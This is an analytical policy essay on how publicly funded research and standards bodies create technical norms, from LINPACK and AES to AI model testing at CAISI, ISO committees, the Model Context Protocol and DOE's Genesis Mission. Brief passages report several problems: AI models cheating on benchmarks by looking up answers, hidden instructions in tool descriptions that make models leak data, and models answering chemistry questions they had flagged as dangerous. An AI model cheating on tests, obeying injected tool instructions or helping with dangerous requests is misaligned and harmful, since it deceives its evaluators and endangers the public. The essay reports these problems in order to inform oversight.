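Hans Meuer and Erich Strohmaier of the University of Mannheim in Germany turned LINPACK into a worldwide norm by starting the TOP500 ranking in 1993 with Jack Dongarra, one of LINPACK's American authors. The test suited them because it gives a single number, runs on almost any machine and already had years of results for comparison. Many computer scientists think it is a poor guide to real work. In 2013 Dongarra and Michael Heroux of Sandia proposed another test that moves data around more as real programs do, and the fastest machines reach only a few per cent of their theoretical speed on it. The TOP500 now publishes both results,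 but LINPACK still decides the ranking. If even one of its inventors can't replace it, the agency that paid for it in the 1970s has little chance of doing so. Although the test is American, Japanese and Chinese machines have repeatedly come first.

ImageNet had a faster and larger effect on AI. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented this collection of millions of photographs in 2009, having paid people online to label them. NSF and companies including Google and Microsoft helped fund it. From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

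In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. ACM SIGGRAPH's *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (2026) calls this "a margin that shocked the field". The team had trained the network on two Nvidia gaming cards with code written in CUDA. Most vision researchers had not taken neural networks very seriously, but within a few years nearly all were using them. The common test made this shift possible because sceptics could not say that the Toronto group had chosen easy pictures.

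The people who make a benchmark can influence what a whole field tries to improve, but they don't choose who wins. The winners of the 2012 ImageNet competition worked in Canada, on research that Canadian public bodies had supported for years when it was unfashionable. Google bought their small company a few months later, so an American firm gained a great deal from an American benchmark and Canadian science. It is hard to say which government's strategy worked.

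### An engineering method: verification and validation

Once the weapons laboratories could no longer test their designs by exploding them, they needed stricter ways to check that a program solves its equations correctly and that the equations match reality. ASCI set up a verification and validation programme for this in the late 1990s. Although the weapon calculations were secret, engineers at Sandia, notably William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano, published long papers on the general method, covering how to estimate numerical errors and how to compare a simulation with an experiment.

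Companies that simulated cars, aircraft and turbines had much the same problem, and engineers began working on a common approach through their professional societies. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published a guide in 1998. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with documents on solid structures in 2006, fluids and heat in 2009, and medical devices in 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration recognises the medical device document, so companies can follow it when simulation is part of their evidence that a device is safe. Staff from Sandia and Los Alamos helped write some of these documents.

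The weapons laboratories deserve only part of the credit for the idea. The Pentagon already had definitions of verification and validation for its military simulations, and the 1998 guide came out when ASCI's programme was just starting. A leading journal of fluids engineering had announced in 1986 that it would no longer accept papers that ignored numerical error. The laboratories mainly added money, full-time specialists and an urgent need, which made the methods more thorough and probably helped them spread sooner.

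Of these cases, this is the closest precedent for a state that hopes to turn its laboratories' ways of testing AI into formal standards, and it is moderately encouraging. Laboratory experts shaped the texts because they had thought about the problem longer than most committee members. But they had to persuade the other members, and the government had no veto. It also took about two decades to get from ASCI's first programme to the standard for medical devices, and AI methods change much faster than that.

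### A public competition: the AES cipher

A cipher is a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. From 1977 the US government's standard cipher was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency. The NSA's role was secret, and many people suspected the agency of weakening the design. By the 1990s the more obvious problem was the key, which had only 56 bits, or about 7 × 10^16 possible values. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days.

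NIST ran the search for a successor in public. In 1997 it invited designs from anyone, on condition that the winner give up any royalties. It accepted 15 entries, and for about a year cryptographers published attacks on one another's ciphers. NIST then picked five finalists, three of them from American teams, and asked for another round of attacks. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Cryptographers at the competition's last conference had also ranked it first in a poll. NIST adopted it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, and international standards bodies later added it to their own list of ciphers. It now protects most web traffic, as well as phones, hard disks and classified US government information.

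Choosing a foreign design surely helped. Suspicions about DES had given other countries reason to distrust an American cipher, and a Belgian cipher that hundreds of rivals had tried to break was much harder to suspect of a hidden weakness. NIST contributed by running a fair contest and accepting the result, which cost far less than developing its own cipher and keeping ahead of everyone else.

NIST took the opposite approach in 2006, when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. Cryptographers soon noticed that whoever had chosen certain constants in it might be able to predict its output. In 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm these fears, NIST told people to stop using the method, and in 2014 it withdrew it. If the NSA did plant a back door, it had real control over a technical norm, but only while the back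 door stayed secret. NIST then had to spend years rebuilding the trust it had earned with AES.

### Why norms stick

A tool becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it, which economists call a network effect. People write guides to it, find its bugs and start new jobs already knowing it. Switching costs are the retraining, rewriting and mistakes involved in moving to another tool.

Suppose 100 computing centres all use scheduler A. By itself, A is worth $100,000 a year to a centre, while a newer scheduler, B, is worth $140,000. Each other centre that uses the same scheduler adds $1,000 a year in shared knowledge and fixes. Switching costs $30,000, once. A centre that stays with A gets $100,000 plus 99 times $1,000, or $199,000 a year. If it moves to B alone, it gets $110,000 in the first year, after the cost of switching, and $140,000 a year after that. It therefore keeps A, even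 though B is worth more by itself.

If all 100 centres moved to B together, each would get $209,000 in the first year and $239,000 a year after that, so all of them would be better off. But in the first year alone, a centre gains from moving only if at least 45 others have already moved, so it may sensibly wait for them even if it knows that B is better. With no switching cost, the threshold would still be 30.

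Livermore was in roughly this position with Slurm, the norm it had created. More than a decade ago its specialists, including some of Slurm's original engineers, decided that traditional schedulers would not cope with machines that mix many kinds of chip and storage. They began writing a new one, Flux, with money from ASCI's successor programme. Dong Ahn, one of the specialists, told Gibson in *The Flux Software Framework Manages and Schedules Modern Supercomputing Workflows* that replacing Slurm across a large centre takes "a multiyear, phased approach". Users also lose some features. Flux Framework's *Migrating from Slurm* warns that restarting Flux kills running jobs and that users can't yet reserve a fixed time in advance.

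Livermore moved from Slurm to Flux, which now schedules jobs on El Capitan. Few large centres seem to have followed. A presentation published by the OpenFabrics Alliance lists six TOP500 machines that use Flux, all at Livermore or Sandia. Livermore was able to switch first because it had unusual machines, needed features that Slurm lacked and employed people who could write them. Having invented Slurm did not give it the power to make other centres switch too.

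Flux's developers found a way around part of the problem by letting a single user run Flux inside a job that another scheduler has started, without asking the centre to change anything. One engineering team got four times as many jobs through by changing about five lines of its script. In the example, this gives a user some of the benefits of B without leaving the other 99 centres. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also put Flux into a software foundation in 2026, which should make it easier for universities and companies to share the work.

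DARPA had a harder time when it tried to change how people program supercomputers. In the 2000s it paid Cray, IBM and Sun to develop new programming languages, and it later gave Cray and IBM nearly $500 million to build prototype machines. *Cray, IBM, Sun Weigh In on Language*, in Dr. Dobb's, reported that some observers doubted at the time that DARPA had enough support or the right approach. None of the three languages displaced Fortran and C++, in which scientists had decades of working programs. Slurm, CUDA and AES are famous partly because they succeeded, so a fair estimate of what research money can do has to include attempts like this one.

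Norms don't last for ever, though. Slurm replaced older schedulers, and economists still argue about how often people get stuck with a much worse technology. The successes here suggest that timing matters a great deal. Slurm arrived as centres were moving to Linux clusters, and CUDA as GPUs were becoming programmable. In both cases users had to learn something new anyway, so the old norm did less to stop them switching. A state that wants to influence AI norms would probably do better to pay for tools that nobody has yet than for improved versions of popular ones.

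### Starting a norm and controlling it

The strategy for AI leadership works only if a state can both start norms and keep the power to change or withhold them. States have used the five routes much more successfully to start norms than to control them.

| Norm | Did US public money start it? | Does the US government control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm | Yes. Livermore wrote it. | No. Nvidia employs the main developers, and anyone may copy the code. |
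| CUDA | Partly. Public money helped to pay for Brook, and Nvidia built CUDA. | No. Nvidia owns it. |
| LINPACK and ImageNet | LINPACK largely, ImageNet partly. | No. Anyone can use them, and rivals can win. |
| Verification and validation | Partly. The weapons laboratories developed and spread it. | Slightly. Government experts have seats on the committees. |
| AES | Yes, by running the contest. Belgians designed the cipher. | Partly. NIST can revise its own standard, but not everyone else's products. |

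Openness accounts for much of this pattern. Foreign centres adopted Slurm because they could read it, repair it and keep using it regardless of US policy. Cryptographers trusted AES because they had been free to attack it. If the government had kept the power to withdraw either one, other countries would have had a good reason to choose something else. Most of the features that helped these norms spread also took them out of the government's control.

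CUDA spread around the world while staying closed, as supporters of the strategy could point out. It may be the norm over which the US government has the most leverage, because Nvidia is an American company and the government can restrict what it sells abroad. But the government would have this leverage even if Stanford had never received public funding for Brook. A closed norm also gives other countries a reason to build alternatives. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has built its own counterpart to CUDA for its AI chips, and each new American restriction makes that effort look more worthwhile to the Chinese government.

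A better defence is that a state can benefit from a norm without owning it. Livermore got the scheduler it needed, Slurm, and centres and companies in several countries then helped to improve it. American banks and agencies needed a cipher they could trust, and got AES. A 2018 study for NIST estimated that AES had benefited the US economy by about $250 billion over 20 years, a rough figure but far more than a competition to choose a cipher costs. The government also kept some expertise. When Slurm no longer suited its largest machines, Livermore still had people who could write a replacement, so Nvidia's purchase left it less exposed than a centre that can only buy support.

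This seems right, and it's a good reason to pay for such research. It's a weaker argument for funding research to stay ahead of other countries, because they get many of the same benefits for free. China could use Slurm and AES as freely as the United States could. But that access didn't give it Buck, Dally and the engineers at Livermore, or a company like Nvidia that was ready to hire them.

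## Who writes the tests and standards for AI now

Governments, companies and standards bodies all write norms for AI, but few can make others follow them. Even if a public laboratory invents an excellent test, companies will ignore it unless a law, a contract or their customers give them a reason to run it.

In the United States, CAISI, the small centre inside NIST that tests AI models, does much of this work. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name follows an order for the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Many of the centre's documents still use the old name.

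### From a measurement to a contract

CAISI's method for comparing AI models is an example of a publicly funded norm. The evaluators give a model tasks in fields such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity. When they tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026, they used nine public benchmarks and one of their own, in which the model rewrites software tools in another programming language. They put the results on a single scale, where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten (NIST, 2026).

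Suppose one model solves a certain task half the time, so its odds are 1 to 1. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it 91% of the time. A model rated 200 points higher has odds of about 3.2 to 1 and solves it 76% of the time. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Because old and new models share the scale, CAISI can estimate how long ago an American model reached a Chinese model's level. It put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American leaders, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

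The usefulness of these scores depends on the quality of the test tasks. NIST lists among its open questions how to tell whether a test of maths problems measures mathematical reasoning. Models sometimes cheat, for example by looking up the answer online. Scores also depend on which questions happen to be chosen. If a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, its accuracy on that test is exactly 80%. But if those questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, its accuracy on the whole pool could easily be anywhere between 72% and 88%, and a rival that got 84 right may be no better. NIST's guidance distinguishes accuracy on the test from accuracy on the whole pool and, as Executive Gov reports, recommends statistical models that estimate the uncertainty better.

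CAISI then drafted a voluntary guide to running such tests and, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, asked for comments by the end of March 2026. Universities can influence the text at this stage. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered findings on the reliability of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own.

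Getting a method through a standards body is harder, because NIST can't adopt an international standard and US policy leaves the lead to private industry. In 2025 NIST began writing "zero drafts", early texts that a standards committee can take over and change, with AI testing among the first subjects. A committee that starts from NIST's text will probably keep some of it. Nobody knows how much the finished standards help, and a 2026 NIST report only outlines a way to measure this.

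The last step is a contract or a law. NIST announced that CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, a large federal purchasing agency, test models when buying them for USAi, the government's own AI platform. The agreement gives companies a commercial reason to care about CAISI's methods, although no law seems to require those methods yet.

Congress ordered a framework for managing AI risks at the start of 2021. NIST published it in 2023 and added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it substantially follows that supplement and finds the violation through its own review. The five years between the order and the Texas law taking effect are a short time for a standard, but very long compared with the pace of AI development.

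### A small centre with a large mandate

CAISI has many duties for an agency of its size. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is the companies' main contact in the US government. It tests models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, compares American models with those of "adversary" countries and looks for back doors in the foreign ones. It is also supposed to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

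OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The companies often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can also test capabilities the safeguards would block.

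CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many top technical experts CAISI could hire.

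The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has been standing in since. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will politicise the results, while others hope it will bring the centre more money and attention.

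CAISI is still publishing, although the Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told it to pause public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research. CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July and then worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It has since assessed another model from Z.ai and issued a draft guide on testing how much AI helps people do dangerous things.

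Every assessment NIST lists for 2026 is of a Chinese model, with American models included mainly for comparison. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor published tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Other governments have less reason to trust a tester that publishes assessments only of models from its country's rivals.

Some of the testing is now secret. An executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. Participating companies give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them even to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It suggests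 adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers for money. The government finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Officials have good reason to keep some tests secret, since developers could train their models on public questions and published hacking tests could help attackers. But secret tests lack the openness that helped the AES encryption standard spread, and foreign governments can't adopt a test they aren't allowed to see.

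Scale AI developed DualChem, a chemistry test, with CAISI. As a compromise, they keep the questions private but publish the overall results. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale describes 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at roughly 67%. The models usually answered questions even when they identified them as ones that might be dangerous. The government chose the subject, and Scale, which earns its money by building tests, hopes to develop similar ones in other fields. NIST is also building its own testbed with hidden data, starting with image analysis, according to Bordoloi's *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (2026).

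### What the national laboratories add

A company that wants to test whether its AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon can't grade the model's answers itself, because US law treats most information about weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it. The people who know the correct answers work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and its laboratories, and they can't freely share that information with the company.

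NNSA and Anthropic worked around this problem. From 2024, government specialists questioned Anthropic's model Claude in a secure setting, then gave the company an unclassified list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one, such as a discussion of nuclear medicine. Anthropic generated several hundred artificial conversations of both kinds and used them to develop a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was about 96% accurate, with no false alarms in early tests.

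These tests were too small to establish how well the classifier works in practice. Even if it made no mistakes on 300 harmless conversations, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 per million harmless conversations. The method is still a contribution, because no company could have developed it without knowledge that the government holds. Anthropic also offered to share it with other developers through an industry group, so it could become common practice without a law.

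Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Center for AI Security Research studies attacks on AI systems. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*, the center's director, Edmon Begoli, describes a tool called Lantern for studying these attacks and a planned one, Photon, for checking large numbers of models. Begoli says that assessing a system by hand takes months, but an agency may want to deploy it within a month, so his team uses the laboratory's powerful computers. The partners he names are all federal, including the Department of Homeland Security and DARPA, so methods that suit them may not spread to companies.

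Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* proposes a bigger role for the lab, which would evaluate the reliability, safety and security of AI and build advanced models using its data from weapons tests. The proposal is a request for investment, but few others could offer such data. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that closer work with companies could lead a government to mistake a hacker seeking a company's AI secrets for a spy probing the government's nuclear systems, and to respond far more forcefully.

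### Who votes on international standards

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It has met since 2018. Its participating members are national standards bodies, and each has one vote, regardless of the size of its country or AI industry.

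A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating members vote, eight votes against are enough to stop it. The United States can't block a draft alone and needs a broad coalition to pass one.

The American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit organisation, casts the American vote and takes its position from a group of companies, agencies and other experts. NIST's staff can argue in that group but can't give it orders. China's member is a state agency. A country's officials and its companies' employees don't always have the same interests. The American side nominated the committee's first chair, who worked for Huawei at the time.

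Following ISO and IEC standards is voluntary, but governments often write them into regulations. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade generally requires members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Companies also use the standards to reassure customers. Several large AI and cloud companies have paid auditors to certify that they follow ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations should manage AI.

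The European Union gives standards more legal force. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be suitably accurate and open to human oversight. The European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn these general requirements into technical standards. National standards bodies comment and vote on the drafts. If the Commission accepts a finished standard, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but must show that the method meets the requirements.

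The US government has no vote in this process, although American companies take part through their European subsidiaries. The European committee began writing its own quality management standard rather than simply accepting the international one, ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard is mainly about an organisation's own goals and risks, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights.

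Europe's weakness is that it lacks finished standards. The committee missed its 2025 deadline, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because companies had no finished standards to follow. A legislature can quickly make a standard important, but it still needs people with the expertise to write it.

### China's strategy and the American response

China links research money to standards more directly than the United States does. A 2021 national plan aimed for at least half of state research projects on applied and widely needed technologies to lead to standards by 2025. In 2024, the industry ministry and other agencies called for more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026, and for Chinese participation in at least 20 international ones. These numerical targets may encourage people to produce standards that nobody needs.

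In China, state institutes do much of the work on AI standards and tests. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to the industry ministry, organises committees and drafts texts. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the same ministry, tests AI models. Companies send engineers, but the state can coordinate their positions before an international meeting in a way the US government can't.

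China can also give a test legal weight at home. Companies that offer generative AI to the public have to pass a security assessment, and in 2024 a national standards committee set out the requirements. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company needs another 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second rule discourages companies from passing by making the model refuse everything. Many of the forbidden subjects are political, so other countries are unlikely to copy the whole test, but some may like the general design.

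The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The administration complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It directs the State and Commerce departments to promote approaches that favour innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". NIST repeats this aim in describing CAISI's work in an international network of government AI testers. China is not a member, which makes agreement easier, but the network's papers have no formal standing.

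Egan, Michaels and Withers warn in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that the United States will lose ground to competitors if it lags in shaping AI standards. They add that most of the technical expertise is in a handful of companies, which lack the government's knowledge of national security threats. This is a fair case for a stronger CAISI, but better American experts won't win votes on standards on their own. A small country may want a standard that is cheap to follow and may care little whether it reflects American or Chinese values. CAISI's mandate also includes the word "dominance", which probably doesn't help persuade such a country.

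### Norms that companies write

Anthropic created one of the most widely used norms in AI without a committee. Its Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, is a common way to connect AI models to tools such as databases, calendars and search engines. Connecting 10 AI applications to 100 tools could otherwise require 1,000 separate connectors. A common protocol reduces that to 110, because each application and each tool has to support it only once.

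To connect a tool, its owner runs a small program called a server, which lists the tool's functions and the information each one needs. The application passes this list to the model. When the model chooses a function and provides the information it needs, the application sends the request to the server, which carries it out and returns the result.

OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google soon followed. That December, Anthropic handed it to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's larger rivals had decided that sharing a protocol was worth more than promoting their own, and their customers then had little reason to use anything else. Anthropic's market share can't explain MCP's success, because it was not the largest AI company when it released the protocol.

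The first version of MCP had no standard way to check whether a request was authorised. Anthropic added one within months, but other problems remain, such as hidden instructions in a tool's description that cause a model to leak data. In early 2026, more than a year after MCP's release, NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents, and it has started an initiative on agent standards. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) counts over 80 substantive replies. Their main message was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new regime. NIST can still make agents safer, but it is too late for it to choose how they connect to tools.

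A company can set a technical norm and still lose customers to competitors that adopt it. The Chinese company DeepSeek designed its service to accept requests in the format of its American rival OpenAI, so a programmer can switch from OpenAI's models to DeepSeek's by changing a few lines of code.

The leading companies also write their own safety frameworks. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and says which test results would count as a warning. It promises stronger safeguards, or a delay, if a model produces those results. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023. In 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese firm now known as Z.ai, promised governments they would do something similar. These frameworks contain practical detail that few officials could have written, but each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.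 In 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The US government has mostly been content with this arrangement. When it announced a voluntary accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). California has gone further with a 2025 law that requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to explain how they take national and international standards into account. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for signatories to have such a framework.

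### Expertise, customers and law

Public expertise matters most where companies can't get the knowledge any other way, most clearly in nuclear weapons. It matters less in general tests of ability. Nine of the ten benchmarks in CAISI's DeepSeek comparison were already in wide public use. If CAISI closed, companies would keep publishing their scores, but buyers would lose a tester that doesn't profit from the result.

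A few large companies and their customers decide how AI products connect to one another. The White House seems to expect market share to settle other norms too. Its *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards", and promises to export American technology "from chips to models to standards". On this theory, national laboratories and universities matter mainly to the extent that they help American companies sell. The theory fits the Model Context Protocol (MCP) well, but Europeans still write their own rules for the American models they use every day.

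Laws decide what a company must do in a particular market, and through them the EU and China have more influence than their shares of the AI industry would suggest. But legislators usually borrow existing methods. Texas drew on NIST's, while California and the EU built on what companies were already doing. A publicly funded laboratory therefore has its best chance to shape a norm before the law exists, by having a tested method ready when legislators need one. CAISI could do this for frontier models, but it would have to publish its work on American models as well as Chinese ones, which is hard with $10 million a year and no permanent director.

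## The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, the largest current attempt to gain AI leadership through public research. Genesis aims to use companies' AI models in science, whereas CAISI tests them. DOE is building a shared platform for researchers at universities, companies and its own laboratories. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, runs the programme.

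The White House (2025) order gave DOE 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one of them. The order came with no money because, as LawAI, a legal research institute, points out, an executive order can't provide new funding or legal authority. Genesis therefore depends on Congress, other agencies and companies.

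### What doubling would mean

The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), an account of the mission's first year, gives the goal as doubling American scientific productivity and impact within a decade. That would take growth of about 7.2% a year, but it's much less clear which measure of productivity or impact has to grow.

Productivity is output divided by input. If 1,000 researchers make 100 useful discoveries a year, and the government hires 1,000 more who make another 100, output doubles but productivity doesn't change. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives a different goal, to "double America's R&D output", which higher spending could achieve without any AI.

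Scientific output also has no obvious unit. Papers are easiest to count, but AI makes them easier to write, so their number could double with little change in what scientists know. Citations take years to build up, and patents leave out most basic science. A better measure might be the time and cost of reaching a fixed result, such as a battery material that meets a given specification, although this works only for the kinds of results people already got before AI.

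DOE does not seem to have published a baseline for any of these measures. Without one, officials in 2035 could pick whichever measure had risen most. They would also need a comparison group, since scientists outside Genesis use AI too. DOE received over 5,000 proposals and chose fewer than 300, so it could follow the teams that narrowly missed out and compare their results with those of the winners.

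DOE does plan to test individual projects. According to a Department of Energy presentation on the call for proposals, a small first-phase team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. It must measure whether AI is giving it an advantage, and after about six months DOE decides whether the team may compete for $6 million to $15 million over three years. This is much closer to a real measurement than the national goal is, but the team makes the assessment itself and has a financial incentive to report an advantage.

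### The platform, part by part

The supercomputers are the most visible part of the Genesis Mission. Lux, at Oak Ridge, is the first, and AMD is sharing the cost with DOE. Equinox and Solstice come from a partnership with Oracle and Nvidia, and Oak Ridge will later get a larger machine called Discovery. When DOE announced Lux in October 2025, it expected to have it running early the next year, according to FedScoop's *Energy reveals plans for two new AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge* (2025). By July 2026, AMD expected the funded projects to start using it in October. Lux entered the TOP500 in 14th place in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Lux was late by the original schedule, but a year is still fast for a government supercomputer.

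The American Science Cloud connects the laboratories so that a researcher can log in once and use several laboratories' computers and data. Single sign-on is hard to set up because each laboratory has its own accounts and security rules. Gina Tourassi, who runs computing at Oak Ridge, called it an administrative challenge as well as a technical one.

Data may be the hardest part of the mission. The laboratories have decades of experimental results, but many are raw. A temperature reading is little use for training a model if nobody recorded the unit or noticed that the sensor was broken that day. DOE has teams that find out what data exist, write common rules for describing them, and use AI to do some of the cleaning. One of the 26 challenges DOE published in early 2026 consists largely of digitising eight decades of nuclear research. The laboratories can also produce new data by running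 detailed simulations. CSIS considers this one of their main attractions for AI companies that are running short of good training data.

Many of the scientific models are surrogates, which are fast approximations of slow simulations. A team might run a fusion simulation 10,000 times with different settings, train a neural network on the results, and use the network to predict the results of other settings. Its predictions take almost no time, but they can be badly wrong for conditions unlike those it was trained on. Engineers therefore still need to do the kind of verification and validation that ASCI's laboratories developed. A digital twin is a model of one particular machine, such as a reactor, that takes in readings from the real machine.

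Agents connect these parts. A researcher can ask a general-purpose model to plan a study, run a surrogate, start a full simulation where the surrogate looks unreliable, and write up the results. In an automated laboratory, an agent can also choose which material to make next. A robot makes it, an instrument measures it, and the agent uses the measurement to choose again. NSF has committed $380 million to 20 such laboratories, according to GovConWire. Agents could save a lot of time where scientists now spend days between experiments deciding what to do, but much less where the experiment itself is slow, such as when a sample has to spend eight hours in a furnace.

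On the platform, DOE's agents reach their tools partly through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic wrote, so the government is adopting that technical norm rather than setting it. It has a better chance of setting norms for data, because many scientific fields have no settled way of preparing measurements for AI, and DOE owns a great deal of the data and many of the instruments. If DOE's rules are good, outside scientists who want to use the data will have a reason to adopt them.

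### One challenge, from data to result

In the challenge "Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy," DOE hopes AI will make decisions about the electricity grid 20 to 100 times faster and improve cost and reliability by up to 10%.

The work starts with a description of the grid's lines, generators and customers. Planners use it to calculate how power would flow under given conditions. For each junction *i* in the network, the calculation has to satisfy

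P_i = Σ_k V_i V_k (G_ik cos θ_ik + B_ik sin θ_ik)

P_i is the power entering the grid at junction *i*, V is voltage, and θ_ik is the difference in timing between the voltages at junctions *i* and *k*. G and B describe the electrical properties of the lines. A similar equation describes reactive power, which keeps voltages steady. Nobody can solve thousands of these equations directly, so a program guesses the voltages and improves the guess until the equations balance.

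Planners need to repeat this many times because the grid has to keep working when something breaks. A grid with 10,000 lines has 10,000 possible single failures but about 50 million possible pairs of failures. Checking every pair under 20 combinations of weather and demand takes about a billion calculations. The goal of GridFM 2.0, a project led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours.

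To build a surrogate, a team would typically run the slower program on a large sample of cases and train the surrogate on the results. The team would then test the surrogate on cases left out of training and check that its predictions satisfy the equations. Planners could run the surrogate on every case and the slower program only on those that look dangerous. The surrogate's most serious mistake would be to label a dangerous case as safe, because nobody would then check that case with the slower program.

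A billion scenarios a day is about 11,600 a second. If the conventional program takes a tenth of a second per scenario, about 1,200 processors running in parallel could finish in a day without AI, and a national laboratory has far more than that. The surrogate's main benefit might be that an ordinary electricity company could afford to do the same.

Faster simulation also doesn't speed up decisions by the same factor. If simulation takes a fraction *p* of a decision's time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole decision becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. When simulation takes half the time, making it 100 times faster only about doubles the overall speed. Decisions could become 20 times faster this way only if simulation accounted for at least 95% of the time. A company that wants to connect a power station also waits for permits, data and negotiations over who pays. AI agents might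 help with some of these, and another DOE team, GRID-UNI, is working on agents for the grid.

DOE still describes GridFM 2.0's billion scenarios as future work. The reliability target will be hard to judge even later, because a 1% improvement would technically count as "up to 10%".

### Announcements, spending and results

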